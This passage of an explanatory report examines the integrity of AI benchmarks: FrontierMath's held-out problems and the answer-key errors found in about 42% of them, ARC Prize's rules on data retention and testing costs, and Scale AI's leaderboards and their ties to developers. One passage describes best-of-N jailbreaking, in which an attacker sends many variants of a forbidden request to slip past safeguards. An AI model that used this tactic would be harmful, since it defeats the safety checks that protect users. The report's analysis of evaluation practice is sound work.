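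Epoch AI described the GPT-5.2 Pro result as "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that OpenAI had tuned the model so closely to the problems it holds that it does worse on others. That is literally true, but if the shared problems are harder, the difference in difficulty can hide an advantage from having access to them. Suppose that a model as strong as GPT-5.4 Pro, from a company with no access, would solve 11 of the 20 held-out problems and only 3 of the 28 shared ones. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 7 of the shared ones. Access would then account for the four extra problems, more than doubling the score on the shared set, yet OpenAI's model would still do far worse on the shared problems than on the held-out ones.

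The opposite may be true in Tiers 1–3. Epoch was still finalising the 50 held-out problems in January 2025, after OpenAI had already tested o3 on 180 others. If many of the held-out problems came late, they may have come from different mathematicians, or from a period when Epoch was asking for harder work. That alone could produce a ten-point gap. Fisher's test assumes that problems were assigned to the two groups at random, and nothing in Epoch's accounts suggests that they were.

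### Using rivals as a yardstick

The way round this is to bring in models from developers that don't have the problems. If the shared problems in Tier 4 are simply harder, Google's and Anthropic's models should find them harder too. So one works out the gap for OpenAI's model, works out the gap for a rival's, and subtracts:

advantage = (OpenAI's shared score − OpenAI's held-out score) − (rival's shared score − rival's held-out score)

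Economists call this a difference in differences. In the invented example above, the rival's gap is 11% minus 55%, or −44 points, and OpenAI's is −30, so the estimated advantage is 14 points. If the rival's gap were also −30, the estimate would be zero.

The calculation assumes that the two groups of problems would differ in difficulty by the same amount for both companies. That fails if, for example, the shared group has more number theory and OpenAI's models are unusually good at it. Comparing OpenAI with several rivals reduces this risk.

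Epoch AI must have the figures, since it knows which problems are in each group and has tested models from every major developer. But when it compared GPT-5 Pro with Google's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think and xAI's Grok 4 Heavy, it gave the split only for GPT-5 Pro. Its posts on GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro also give the split only for those models.

Outsiders can work out some details from published results by arithmetic. *AI co-mathematician* (2026) describes a Google system that Epoch tested on Tier 4 under unusually strict conditions. Epoch's staff typed in the problems themselves, and the developers saw neither the problems nor the system's work on them. The paper reports that the system solved 23 of the 48 problems, including three that no earlier system had solved, and missed two that some earlier system had solved. Earlier systems had therefore solved 22 problems between them, and Google's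 solved 20 of those. The 18 problems that GPT-5.4 Pro solved must be among the 22, so Google's system missed at most two of them.

That limits how the problems Google's system solved could be split between the two sets. At one extreme, it solved 9 of the 20 held-out problems (45%) and 14 of the 28 shared ones (50%). OpenAI's model would then have been relatively weak on the problems OpenAI holds, and the formula would show no advantage. At the other extreme, Google's system solved 18 of the held-out problems (90%) and 5 of the shared ones (18%), and the formula gives OpenAI an advantage of about 42 points. The actual split is presumably somewhere between, and Epoch could settle the question by stating it.

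Better still, it could publish a table with a row for each problem, showing which models solved the problem and whether OpenAI has the solution. This would reveal almost nothing about the mathematics. Anyone could then run the comparison for every developer at once and compare models problem by problem, which removes much of the noise caused by differences in difficulty.

The results would still need careful handling, because some of the answers counted as wrong were server failures. Epoch AI had trouble with several developers' servers, and it marked a problem wrong if Gemini 3 Pro's connection kept failing. This happened on 3 of the 48 Tier 4 problems. If all three were in the held-out portion, they would lower Google's score there by 15 points. The servers failed on 8 of the 48 problems with an early version of Grok 4.

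### Advantages that cancel out

Comparing with rivals deals with differences in difficulty. It doesn't deal with anything that helps OpenAI equally on both groups of problems.

The economist Paul Romer objected early on to letting OpenAI read the statements of the held-out problems in Tiers 1–3. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that the proper test would use problems that no one at OpenAI had seen in advance. He accused the two organisations of going through the motions of a held-out set. The accusation is harsh, but he has a point about what the comparison can measure. If OpenAI ordered practice problems to match the topics in the statements, its models would improve on all 290 problems, and comparing scores on the held-out problems with scores on the rest would not reveal the improvement. The comparison can reveal only the added benefit of having the solutions.

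The held-out part of Tier 4 comes closer to what Romer wanted, since Epoch kept back the statements too. (Epoch did run GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so the statements have passed through OpenAI's servers since.)

Another problem is that high scores make the use of stolen answers harder to detect. If a model solves 95% of the held-out problems, even a complete set of stolen answers can raise its score on the shared ones by only 5 points, and at that level the Tiers 1–3 check can reliably detect only a gap of about 9 points or more. FrontierMath scores are getting close to that level. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Comparing held-out and shared problems was most informative when models solved around half of them.

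### ARC Prize's permitted gap

The ARC Prize Foundation has a similar check for its reasoning puzzles, comparing a system's scores on a public set, which anyone can train on, with its scores on a semi-private set. A system that does much better on the public puzzles has probably learned those puzzles rather than how to solve new ones.

ARC Prize has made this a rule for the open-source systems it selects from outside researchers' submissions and verifies. It accepts a new score only if the public and semi-private results differ by no more than 10 percentage points on ARC-AGI-1, 3 on ARC-AGI-2 and 15 on ARC-AGI-3. The limits vary because the sets differ in difficulty. On ARC-AGI-1 the public puzzles are easier, so legitimate scores should be higher on them. On ARC-AGI-2 the two sets are closely matched. On ARC-AGI-3, which consists of small interactive games, the public games are harder, so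 the semi-private score should be higher.

ARC Prize deserves credit for publishing both the numbers and the direction it expects, which is the information about difficulty that FrontierMath lacks. The rule is rather crude, though, because it counts only the size of the difference. Suppose a system scores 60% on the public ARC-AGI-3 games and 46% on the semi-private ones. It passes by one point, although ARC Prize expects honest results to be higher on the semi-private games. If honest results are typically 10 points higher on those games, this system's difference is 24 points away from the typical one.

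The 3-point limit may have the opposite fault. If each set had 100 puzzles and a system's results behaved like coin tosses, with an even chance of solving each puzzle, the two scores would differ by more than 3 points about three times in five. Real puzzles vary in difficulty, which makes the scores vary somewhat less, and a system that solves very few or nearly all of them is less likely to exceed the limit. But an honest system with a mid-range score could well fail.

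For the big developers' models, ARC Prize watches how the gap between public and semi-private scores changes over time. Unlike with FrontierMath, a shrinking gap is the warning sign. People have been able to train on the public puzzles from the start, so models normally score somewhat higher on them. If the semi-private puzzles leak, developers' models gain the same advantage on those, and the two scores converge. If one year's best model scores 70% on the public set and 60% on the semi-private one, and the next year's scores 85% and 84%, the semi-private puzzles may have got into the training data.

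The gap can also narrow without a leak, either because the newer model is better at solving unfamiliar puzzles or because both scores are close to 100%. On ARC-AGI-3, a leak would widen the gap instead, because the semi-private score should already be the higher one. ARC Prize says only that a narrowing gap "can signal" exposure, which is about as much as the evidence supports. Testing on new puzzles is the best way to tell a leak from real progress, since a model that did well only because it had seen the old puzzles will do worse on new ones.

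### Errors in 42% of the problems

All of these comparisons take for granted that the custodian's answers are right. For FrontierMath, many of them weren't.

In January 2026, while testing GPT-5.2 Pro, Epoch AI noticed faults in two Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grading program, so Epoch regraded the existing answers, and five models gained a point. The other had an error in the problem statement, so Epoch corrected it and gave it again to every model that had scored over 10% on Tier 4. Two of them solved it. All the models that gained from either repair were OpenAI's. That may be because OpenAI had most of the strongest models at the time, but Epoch chose the 10% threshold, and weaker models didn't get a second try at the corrected problem.

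Epoch also found a misprint in one of its public sample problems. Several models had correctly answered the problem as printed, but Epoch's grader had marked them wrong.

Epoch then used AI to review the whole benchmark. On 11 May 2026, it posted a notice in its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* that the review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that Epoch believed most of the flags were valid. It promised corrected scores after human review. When it released version 2 a month later, the figure had risen to 42%. Epoch says it corrected 135 problems, 123 in Tiers 1–3 and 12 in Tier 4.

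In the spring, GPT-5.4 Pro set a record on the first version, with 50% on Tiers 1–3 and 38% on Tier 4. On version 2, it scored 82% and 59% (Doroshenko, 2026, *AI Benchmark Digest*). Only 172 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 of the first version, or 57%, were sound. Some of the faulty problems may still have had a correct answer on file, but if none did, a model could not have scored much above 57% by solving the problems correctly, and GPT-5.4 Pro's 50% was close to the maximum.

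Epoch AI says the models' rankings stayed similar and their scores rose across the board. This makes sense, because a wrong answer key penalises every model that solves the problem, whoever built it. FrontierMath showed roughly which company was ahead even though two in five of its problems were faulty, but it led people to badly underestimate how much mathematics AI could do.

That kind of mistake would be more serious in a test for dangerous capabilities. A developer or a government may decide that a model needs stronger safeguards once it passes a fixed score, such as the average for human experts. If a private biology test had as many wrong answers as FrontierMath did, a model could be capable enough to need those safeguards while its recorded score stayed well below the threshold. The custodian would have to find the errors, since nobody else could.

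An AI-assisted audit can also introduce bias. If reviewers look for errors where one company's model disagrees with the official answer, they'll tend to find the errors that lowered that company's score and miss those that lowered its rivals' scores. Human checking prevents false corrections but doesn't find the errors the model failed to flag. Judging by Epoch's list of funders, OpenAI had some part in the audit, so this bias is a fair concern. The outcome is reassuring, since Anthropic's model ranked first in both tables after the audit.

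### What the errors reveal about access

The audit makes the split scores for GPT-5.4 Pro and earlier models less reliable, because they all came from the faulty version of the test. In Tiers 1–3, five or six extra faulty problems among the 53 held-out ones would be enough to explain the whole ten-point gap. In Tier 4, where 19 of the 50 problems had errors, the shared problems may have looked harder only because more of them were wrong. Outsiders can't tell whether errors explain either result, because Epoch's list of changes groups the corrections by tier, not by who has the solutions.

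But the errors also provide some evidence in OpenAI's favour, and it is better than any from the split scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved about 145 private problems in Tiers 1–3 on the first version and 235 on the second, so it solved at least 90 that Epoch had previously marked wrong. At most 31 of these can be held-out problems, because it had already solved 22 of the 53 held-out problems. The other 59 or so must be problems for which OpenAI had Epoch's original solution.

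If OpenAI had trained the model to recite those solutions, it would have given the old official answers, and the old grader would have marked them right. Instead the model solved the problems, and its answers disagreed with the copy on OpenAI's servers. The model came out before the corrections, so it can't have learned the new answers either. Some of the improvement may come from changes in how Epoch ran the test, or from luck on a second attempt, but it would be hard to explain 59 problems that way.

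This is evidence only against memorised answers. OpenAI could still have used the problems to choose between model versions or adjust the model's settings, and errors in the answer key would have made that less effective but not useless. A new split on the corrected problems would help. GPT-5.4 Pro is probably the best model for it, because it is strong enough to solve most of the problems and old enough not to have seen the corrections.

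A problem can also be easier than its author intended, even if it contains no errors. GPT-5.4 Pro solved one Tier 4 problem that had defeated every other model, apparently by finding a 2011 preprint that let it skip much of the work. According to Epoch AI, the problem's author hadn't known about the preprint. GPT-5.2 Pro solved two problems by Jay Pantone, who works on counting problems. Pantone accepted the solutions but noted that they used numerical shortcuts he hadn't intended. Epoch deserves credit for asking the problem authors and reporting what they said, because readers would otherwise have seen only correct answers to "research-level" problems.

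### Errors in tests that anyone can read

Epoch took 19 months to find and correct the errors in FrontierMath, from its launch in November 2024 to June 2026. Public tests have a mixed record on this, even though anyone can check them.

MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge released in 2020, and for years its scores were among those developers quoted most. Outsiders were still finding errors in it six years later. On 1 December 2026, Liang Yue and Eric Vance, two researchers at the University of Colorado Boulder, posted a list of its wrong answers. They had run four models each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on 5,406 of the questions. EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026) reports that 63 of 69 disputed questions had an incorrect official answer, and that the answer the models shared was right in 61 cases.

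The 63 errors are just over 1% of the questions, against 42% for FrontierMath, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Epoch reviewed every problem, while a search limited to questions where models disagreed with the official answers will miss any error the models share. It's also much easier to write a correct multiple-choice question about geography than a correct research problem in algebraic geometry.

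FrontierMath's own public samples are a closer comparison. The misprinted sample was in a set dated 28 February 2025, and Epoch corrected it on 23 January 2026, almost eleven months later. Anyone could have spotted the misprint in that time, and several models had consistently given the "wrong" answer, which was a strong hint that the problem contained an error. Publication lets people look for errors, but few will spend a day checking a sample problem unpaid.

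AI sped up the checking in both cases. A person needs to look only at the questions where several strong models agree on an answer that differs from the official one. Yue and Vance could do this without asking anybody, and anyone who doubts them can repeat it. Only Epoch and OpenAI could have done the same for FrontierMath. Epoch had all the answers, and OpenAI had most of them, along with some of the best models in the world. Staff at other developers could see at most that their model had scored lower than they expected.

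Tests in formal mathematics have similar trouble. A computer can check that each proof is valid, but not that someone entered the intended problem correctly. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026), an audit of several such public tests, describes how Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, solved a problem of the mathematician Paul Erdős, number 124 in a public database. The database's version was weaker than the one Erdős had in mind, and nobody noticed until Aristotle found a trivial proof. In another problem from the same database, someone had written that *m* must not be zero when it should have been *n*. Other people could see these errors because the statements were public. If a model had solved a misstated problem on a private test, outsiders would have seen only a new record.

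A newer kind of test has no secret answers. *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) consists of 68 of Erdős's problems that were still open in August 2026, picked from 652 for their interest and difficulty. All the models get the same problems and the same budget. Nobody has the answers, so nobody can leak them or sell one developer an early look. The problems can still contain mistakes like the one in number 124, and one of the researchers chose which 68 to include, but any mathematician can read the list and object.

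The drawback is that open problems allow only coarse comparisons between models. In the same round of tests that produced GPT-5.4 Pro's record on FrontierMath, Epoch tried the model on a separate set of unsolved problems, and it solved none. A score of zero doesn't show whether a model is close to solving several problems or nowhere near.

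## Questions sent to the developer's servers: the ARC Prize rules

Even a custodian that owns all its questions and shows them to nobody else has to send them to the developer when it tests a closed model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google don't release the weights of their best models (the numbers that a model consists of), so those models run only on computers that the developer owns or rents. The custodian's software sends each question to those computers over the internet and receives the model's answer. By the end of the test, the developer has received every question, and it is the company with the most to gain from knowing them. Developers often keep a record of the questions and answers for a while, to trace faults or catch abuse.

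A custodian can download an open-weight model to its own machines, disconnect those machines from the internet and run the test there, so that the developer learns only the score. The obstacle is that the largest open models need several expensive servers. The ARC Prize Foundation relies on outside servers even for open models. Under its *Official Testing Policy*, if the maker of an open model doesn't sell access to it, the foundation sends the questions to another company that does. That company then receives the questions instead of the developer.

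ARC puzzles are especially easy to exploit once somebody has a copy. In ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, the model sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC Prize doesn't send the solutions, but a developer's staff could work them out quickly. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that at least two members of the public with no special training solved each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle. In the ARC-AGI-3 games, the developer's servers should receive only the screens that the model reaches, which could range from very little of the games, if a weak model never finishes the first level, to nearly everything, if a model finishes every game.

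### Public, semi-private and private puzzles

ARC Prize divides its puzzles into three sets. It publishes one for practice, sends the semi-private set to developers' servers when it tests their models, and reserves the private set for a competition on Kaggle, a website that hosts data science contests. In ARC-AGI-2, the semi-private and private sets have 120 puzzles each.

Contestants upload a program, and Kaggle runs it on the private puzzles with no internet connection, so the program can't send the puzzles anywhere or ask GPT or Claude for help. ARC Prize also makes contestants publish their code before they receive an official private score. This is by far the safest of the foundation's tests, but it excludes every closed model, including those that developers and their investors care most about. ARC Prize therefore added another hidden set and a separate leaderboard in 2024. *Introducing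 the ARC-AGI Public Leaderboard* at one point calls the new set, perhaps more candidly, "semi-public".

Several closed models score above 90% on ARC-AGI-2, whose puzzles have been through many companies' servers, but scores that high don't require a leak. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that four teams scored over 85% on the private ARC-AGI-2 puzzles in the competition results that ARC Prize released on 4 December 2026. The best scored 91.25%, against 24.03% for the previous year's winner. An offline program with no access to the private puzzles therefore did about as well on a similar set as the closed models did on theirs.

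### What the testing rules do

ARC Prize requires zero data retention from every company whose servers it uses, which means the company promises not to store the puzzles or the model's answers. ARC Prize also signs confidentiality agreements where they apply. It turns off web search during tests because a model could spread a puzzle further by typing part of it into a search engine. ARC Prize admits that the puzzles may still leak slowly.

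The number of tests makes that more likely, because one engineer at one company leaving a logging tool switched on would be enough. ARC Prize's *Results* gives ARC-AGI-2 scores for 38 entries from 14 companies, covering models released between 9 June and 20 November 2026. If all of these are semi-private scores, as they should be under the policy, the same 120 puzzles went out at least 38 times. CAISI has also run them.

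ARC Prize uses a single run for each score. This limits the cost and the exposure of the puzzles, and it stops a developer from reporting the best of several attempts. But a single run leaves some noise in the score. At a true score of 90% on 120 puzzles, chance alone gives a standard error of almost three percentage points.

But the rule applies to each combination of settings, and a model can have many. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results from September 2026 at several levels of reasoning effort, with two different harnesses (the software that shows the game to the model and passes on its moves). Testing four of those levels with both harnesses takes eight passes over the semi-private games. With the more favourable harness, the four scores ranged from 98.4% to 99.9%. The headline figure was the 99.9%, which came from the "high" setting rather than "max". Choosing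 the best of four scores made little difference here, but it could matter for a model with mid-range scores.

ARC Prize also states that no semi-private run can cost more than $10,000. Those eight runs cost between $17,332 and $48,090 each.

ARC Prize made another exception in December 2024, when OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the limit and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing, according to an announcement by ARC Prize's co-founder François Chollet that Willison (2024) reproduced. In *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize acknowledges that a run of that model on 55 semi-private games also went over $10,000, and promises a firm maximum per game. To its credit, ARC Prize publishes what its tests cost, which is how outsiders know about these exceptions. But a cap that it exceeds almost fivefold doesn't limit spending, and ARC Prize should state the real limit in its written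 policy.

The remaining defence is to replace the puzzles. ARC Prize aims to release a new benchmark about once a year, so that anything leaked from the old one loses its value. ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, and a score of 1.5% was enough for the record in the months that followed. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% in early September, less than six months after the release and before a yearly replacement would be due.

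New puzzles also don't stop a developer from training on others of the same type. Anthropic's Opus 5 raised the ARC-AGI-3 record to 30.2% in July. Its improvement over Opus 4.8 was far smaller on Witness, a private set of puzzle games belonging to Guanghan Ning, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. In a game built from common mechanics, Opus 5 stated the hidden rules before making a move, but in one that combined rules in a less familiar way, it did worse than its predecessor. Ning thinks this pattern fits training on games of that genre, though Witness can't show what data Anthropic used. Greg Kamradt, ARC Prize's president, replied that the results don't rule out a broader gain in reasoning. A retention agreement wouldn't prevent training of this kind, because a developer can write its own games in the style of the public ones.

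### Why ARC Prize wouldn't test Fable 5

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and began keeping all prompts and outputs for 30 days. Customers with zero data retention had to give it up to use the new model. ARC Prize declined to run its verified tests on those terms, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, and said it would post results if it could test the model without handing over its questions. Some other evaluators tested Fable 5 but held back their proprietary prompts.

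Anthropic's reason for retaining requests was to detect attacks, which had nothing to do with benchmarks. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some attacks can be detected only by analyzing many requests together. One example is best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get past the safeguards. If Anthropic deletes each version as soon as the model has answered it, its monitoring software can't compare them.

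By default, no Anthropic employee can read the stored data. A small group of approved reviewers can get access, for example when the monitoring software flags something, and a log they can't alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its software has flagged it or the law requires Anthropic to keep it. The company also says it has never trained on business customers' data without explicit permission (Willing 2026, *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*).

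The added risk ARC Prize avoided by refusing was probably small, with the puzzles kept on file for 30 days under tight control. A dishonest developer can copy the puzzles while its model is solving them, whatever it has promised about storage. Zero data retention mainly guards against accidents at honest companies. If the puzzles aren't on file, an engineer can't unknowingly include them in a training set, and a hacker can't steal them later.

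But ARC Prize had required the same promise of every other company, and it would have had trouble enforcing it after making an exception for Anthropic. That alone probably justified the refusal. The refusal also left one of the strongest public models off the leaderboard, which a custodian anxious to please developers would likely have avoided.

Anthropic then disabled Fable 5 for all customers. JetStream Security's *AI Advisory* quotes a notice in which Anthropic said an order obliged it to do so. ARC Prize continued testing other Anthropic models. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that by 24 July it had semi-private scores for Opus 5, including 90.4% on ARC-AGI-2. Anthropic's retention rule covered Fable, its sister model Mythos and any later models the company designated, which apparently did not include Opus 5.

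Anthropic relaxed its data retention requirement at the start of September, when it launched Fable 5.1. Willing reports that eligible customers could use that model with zero data retention until Anthropic finished a new system that keeps the monitoring data in cloud storage the customer controls. The pressure came from businesses, and more than 100 had discussed the problem with Anthropic. Banks and hospitals couldn't put confidential records into a model that stored them, and Microsoft had restricted its staff's use of Fable 5. There's no sign that ARC Prize's refusal had much influence on the change.

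ARC Prize's table now shows Fable 5 with 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2. Neither Fable 5 nor Fable 5.1 has an ARC-AGI-3 score. Fable 5.2, released on 9 November, has scores on all three. The table doesn't show when verified testing of Fable resumed, because it dates each entry by the model's release. Fable 5's scores are therefore dated 9 June, the day its retention rule took effect. ARC Prize most likely obtained zero data retention at some point, perhaps when Anthropic relaxed the rule in September, but the table gives neither the date of the test nor the terms. ARC Prize ought to record both, because its refusal was so public.

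### Who pays ARC Prize and who runs it

In November 2025 ARC Prize announced its first donations from AI labs, five in total, to build ARC-AGI-3 and get researchers to use it. An undated version of its donation page, *Contribute to Open AI Progress*, lists $100,000 from Google, as well as $25,000 from Nous Research and $10,000 from Prime Intellect, both much smaller AI companies. Logan Kilpatrick, who leads a product team at Google, gave $5,000 personally. The page also lists an undisclosed sum from the investment firm a16z and $2,500 from an anonymous donor, whose anonymity seems to conflict with the policy's promise to disclose all donors.

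The disclosed gifts on that page come to $713,500, of which Google gave 14%. That share is notable but probably too small to be a worry. The cost of testing may create a stronger tie. At retail prices, the eight GPT-6 Astra runs came to about $226,000, nearly a third of the gift total. ARC Prize accepts free use of models from the labs it tests and promises to disclose it. If tests stay this expensive, the foundation will struggle to do without this help, and a developer could make its own model cheaper to test than a rival's.

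The donation page also conflicts with the policy, in which ARC Prize promises sponsors no special influence over the development of its benchmarks. ARC Prize uses the page to offer "select donors" places in advisory groups that contribute to the criteria for the next benchmark, and to tell significant contributors that they may be invited onto the board. The page may be older than the policy, or ARC Prize might not extend the offer to a lab. If either is true, it should say so, because a developer that helped set the criteria for ARC-AGI-4 would know what to train for before its competitors.

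Chollet and Mike Knoop, who started ARC Prize in 2024, also run an AI company called Ndea. The donation page lists them and Kamradt as the three board members. The recusal rule requires board members and staff to disclose any personal interest, such as shares or a job offer, in a lab whose models ARC Prize tests, and to stay out of decisions about that lab. Ndea isn't one of the 14 companies in the results table, so the rule as written lets the founders take part in decisions about OpenAI and Google, which may be their competitors. It also lets them design benchmarks around abilities that they hope Ndea's systems will have. There's no evidence that they have misused this, and the big labs' scores near 100% give little sign of bias against them. Still, the rule should cover an interest in a competitor of the company being tested, as well as an interest in the company itself.

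Google has more roles than anyone else. It donates to ARC Prize, has its Gemini models tested, and owns Kaggle, which runs the competition and so must handle the private puzzles on its servers. ARC Prize doesn't score Gemini on those puzzles, which makes this less worrying, because a stolen copy would be useful mainly for practice.

The semi-private puzzles are the ones that matter for Gemini, and some of them also pass through Kaggle. When ARC Prize verifies an outside researcher's open-source system, its staff open the researcher's program on Kaggle and swap in the hidden puzzles. Google's results show no sign of an advantage. Its best model scores 94.2% on ARC-AGI-2, between OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% and Anthropic's Fable 5.2 at 93.8%.

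A company that sells access to a closed model needs more than $10 million in monthly revenue to qualify for the verified leaderboard. ARC Prize argues that a developer of that size has to make its model useful to paying customers and so can't risk tuning it for puzzles. This isn't very convincing, since a large developer can spend a tiny part of its budget on practice puzzles without making the model worse at anything else. ARC Prize has a better reason to be selective, since each additional company it tests also receives the semi-private set. A start-up below the threshold therefore has to publish its whole system to be considered for verification, or settle for a community leaderboard that ARC Prize doesn't normally check.

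ARC Prize also listens when large developers object to a result. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026), OpenAI objected that the official harness didn't let its model keep its reasoning from one move to the next or condense long histories. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that a harness built for the benchmark was not allowed but that general settings available to every customer were fair. By September ARC Prize was reporting results with both harnesses, and GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard one and 99.9% with the other. Chollet's distinction is good, and other companies can benefit from it. But the summary table lists GPT-6 only with the higher-scoring harness, and a small developer with the same complaint might have waited longer for an answer.

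OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, quotes Kamradt calling it "the best model we've ever tested". That may well have been true, but the head of a testing body would do better to leave promotion to the developer. However, when OpenAI presented the model's score as a sign of artificial general intelligence, ARC Prize said it was not claiming that, as The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports.

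### Which promises outsiders can check

ARC Prize has an academic panel to reassure people who can't inspect its tests. When it announced the panel in November 2025, it said four professors would audit its testing process, but the current policy names three: Todd Gureckis, Melanie Mitchell and Vishal Misra. They give the policy and general approach a "high-level review" and don't examine every result. They can catch a bad rule this way, but not a run in which somebody forgot to turn on zero data retention.

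| Promise | What outsiders can check | What they have to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Developers don't store the puzzles | Very little; the gap between public and semi-private scores may give a hint | The developer's word |
| The private puzzles stay offline | The contest rules and the winners' published code | Kaggle's and ARC Prize's security |
| One run for each score | The published settings and costs | That ARC Prize made no other runs |
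| At most $10,000 a run | The published costs, which show that ARC Prize has exceeded it | Nothing |
| Results within 30 days of a model's release | The dates of releases and announcements | That ARC Prize publishes every test it makes |
| Disclosure of donors | The donation page | That the list is complete |
| Recusal of people with an interest | Some outside jobs of board members | That they stay out of the decisions |

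The 30-day rule has a gap. ARC Prize tests some models before release, and for those the 30 days start only when the developer releases the model. If the developer never does, ARC Prize doesn't have to publish anything. If a company had three versions tested in private and released only the one with the highest score, the public would see one result from one run, published on time. ARC Prize says that its tests aren't a development tool and that developers shouldn't expect repeated rounds of feedback. This policy should prevent the problem, but a yearly count of unpublished tests would let people check that it does.

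Zero data retention, the developer's agreement to delete the puzzles, is the most important promise and the hardest to check. ARC Prize can confirm that a contract exists and that the right setting is on. But unless the model runs on hardware that its developer can't read, ARC Prize can't tell whether a backup system or a debugging tool kept a copy. If it found a breach, it could remove the results and ban the company, which would hurt because all the major developers quote the leaderboard. But it would probably need a whistleblower or a very clumsy leak to find one.

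## Graders who also sell to the developers they grade

ARC Prize's largest disclosed gift from a developer was $100,000. Scale AI receives far more from developers. It hires people to write, label and correct the examples that companies use to train their models, and it ranks those companies' models on public leaderboards. *Meta stake triggers Scale client exodus*, by the private-company research firm Sacra, estimates that Scale was earning $1.5 billion a year by the end of 2024. Google alone had planned to spend about $200 million with Scale in 2025.

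Selling training data and grading models are complementary businesses. A company that already employs lawyers, nurses and programmers to write training examples can ask some of them to write test questions, and a well-known leaderboard advertises the company to developers who buy training data. But the leaderboard also publicly ranks the products of Scale's customers.

### What Scale promised

Scale launched the SEAL leaderboards, named after its Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, on 29 May 2024. The four leaderboards covered coding, mathematics, instruction following and Spanish. According to *Private Benchmarks for Fairer Tests*, they ranked 11 models from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral and OpenAI.

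In *Scale's SEAL Research Lab Launches Expert-Evaluated LLM Leaderboards* (2024), Scale AI promised private datasets that "can't be gamed" and were "all funded and developed by Scale". Experts wrote the prompts from scratch, and the people who judged the answers had to pass interviews and trial tasks with known answers. Scale also planned to have outside organisations help review its work.

Scale funded the leaderboards itself, so no developer paid for them directly, but developers were still among Scale's main customers. On the same day, Scale announced the general release of Scale Evaluation, a platform that helps developers find weaknesses in their models and improve them. A developer unhappy with its SEAL ranking could go to Scale for help improving its model.

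Scale's strictest promise dealt with leaks through developers' servers. By default, Scale would rank a model only if its developer had never received the prompts before. It might make exceptions for major launches, but it would grey out those models and add a warning. This is a better safeguard than zero data retention because it works even if the developer keeps every prompt it receives. It's also expensive, because Scale needs four sets of prompts for a developer that releases four models a year, months apart.

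Scale AI introduced Scale Labs in March 2026 as a research hub building on SEAL's work, and the Scale Labs front page still states the first-time rule. Scale can't be applying that rule to its legal leaderboard, because the leaderboard lists 15 OpenAI models released over more than a year. The rule would achieve little there anyway, since Scale has put at least some of the questions online. But Scale should specify which leaderboards the rule still covers.

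Scale also took on a semi-official role when it agreed to design tests with the US AI Safety Institute, since renamed CAISI, and to run them for developers that volunteered. In its announcement, Scale described this as testing by "independent entities", which would save governments the cost of building their own operation. Developers could choose whether to share their results with the institute, so a developer could keep a bad result between itself and Scale, which might also be selling it training data.

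### Meta buys 49%

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for a 49% stake in Scale that Fortune (2026) describes as non-voting. Scale's co-founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, became Meta's first chief AI officer and head of Meta Superintelligence Labs, the unit behind its Muse models.

Within days of Meta's deal with Scale, OpenAI confirmed that it was phasing out its work with Scale, and Google reportedly planned to leave too (Metz, 2025, *OpenAI is phasing out Scale AI work following startup's Meta deal*). The deal had raised concerns that Meta could learn about its rivals' plans, since an order for training data shows what a company is trying to improve. OpenAI said instead that it needed more specialised expertise, that Scale supplied only a small fraction of its data, and that it had started winding down the work before the deal. That may be true, but right after the deal OpenAI's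 chief financial officer had signalled that the company meant to keep working with Scale. OODA Loop reports that Scale lost other notable customers and announced job cuts in the following months.

Meta might also have learned something about Scale's private test sets. Metz reported that other Scale employees were expected to follow Wang to Meta, and anyone who had worked on SEAL would bring their knowledge of the questions. There's no evidence that Meta used it, and the risk has probably faded because none of the four original leaderboards is on the current front page.

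Governments still use Scale as an evaluator. On 12 November 2026, Scale released a legal reasoning test with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, covering 19 models and 1,860 scenarios. Writing for Scale, Sehwag (2026) says in *Scale and Singapore's IMDA Advance AI Evaluation with New Legal Reasoning Benchmark* that governments need ways to "independently assess" AI systems.

### Meta's models on Scale's leaderboards

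In October 2026 the Scale Labs front page showed 19 leaderboards, and Meta's models were first on at least five of them. These are some of its best and worst results:

| Leaderboard | What it tests | Best Meta model | Best model from another company |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistressBench | Support for people in crisis | Muse Spark 1.2, first (88.4) | Outside the top three |
| Professional Reasoning, Finance | Advice on financial questions | Muse Spark 1.3, first (59.5) | Outside the top three |
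| Professional Reasoning, Legal | Advice on legal questions | Muse Spark 1.3, first (61.6) | Outside the top three |
| HiL-Bench | Asking for missing information | Muse Wonder 1.0, first (79.7) | GPT-6 Astra, third (65.3) |
| MCP Atlas | Use of software tools | Muse Spark 1.1, first (88.1) | Fable 5.1, second (87.2) |
| SWE-Bench Pro V2 Full | Programming | Outside the top three | Opus 5, first (99.4) |
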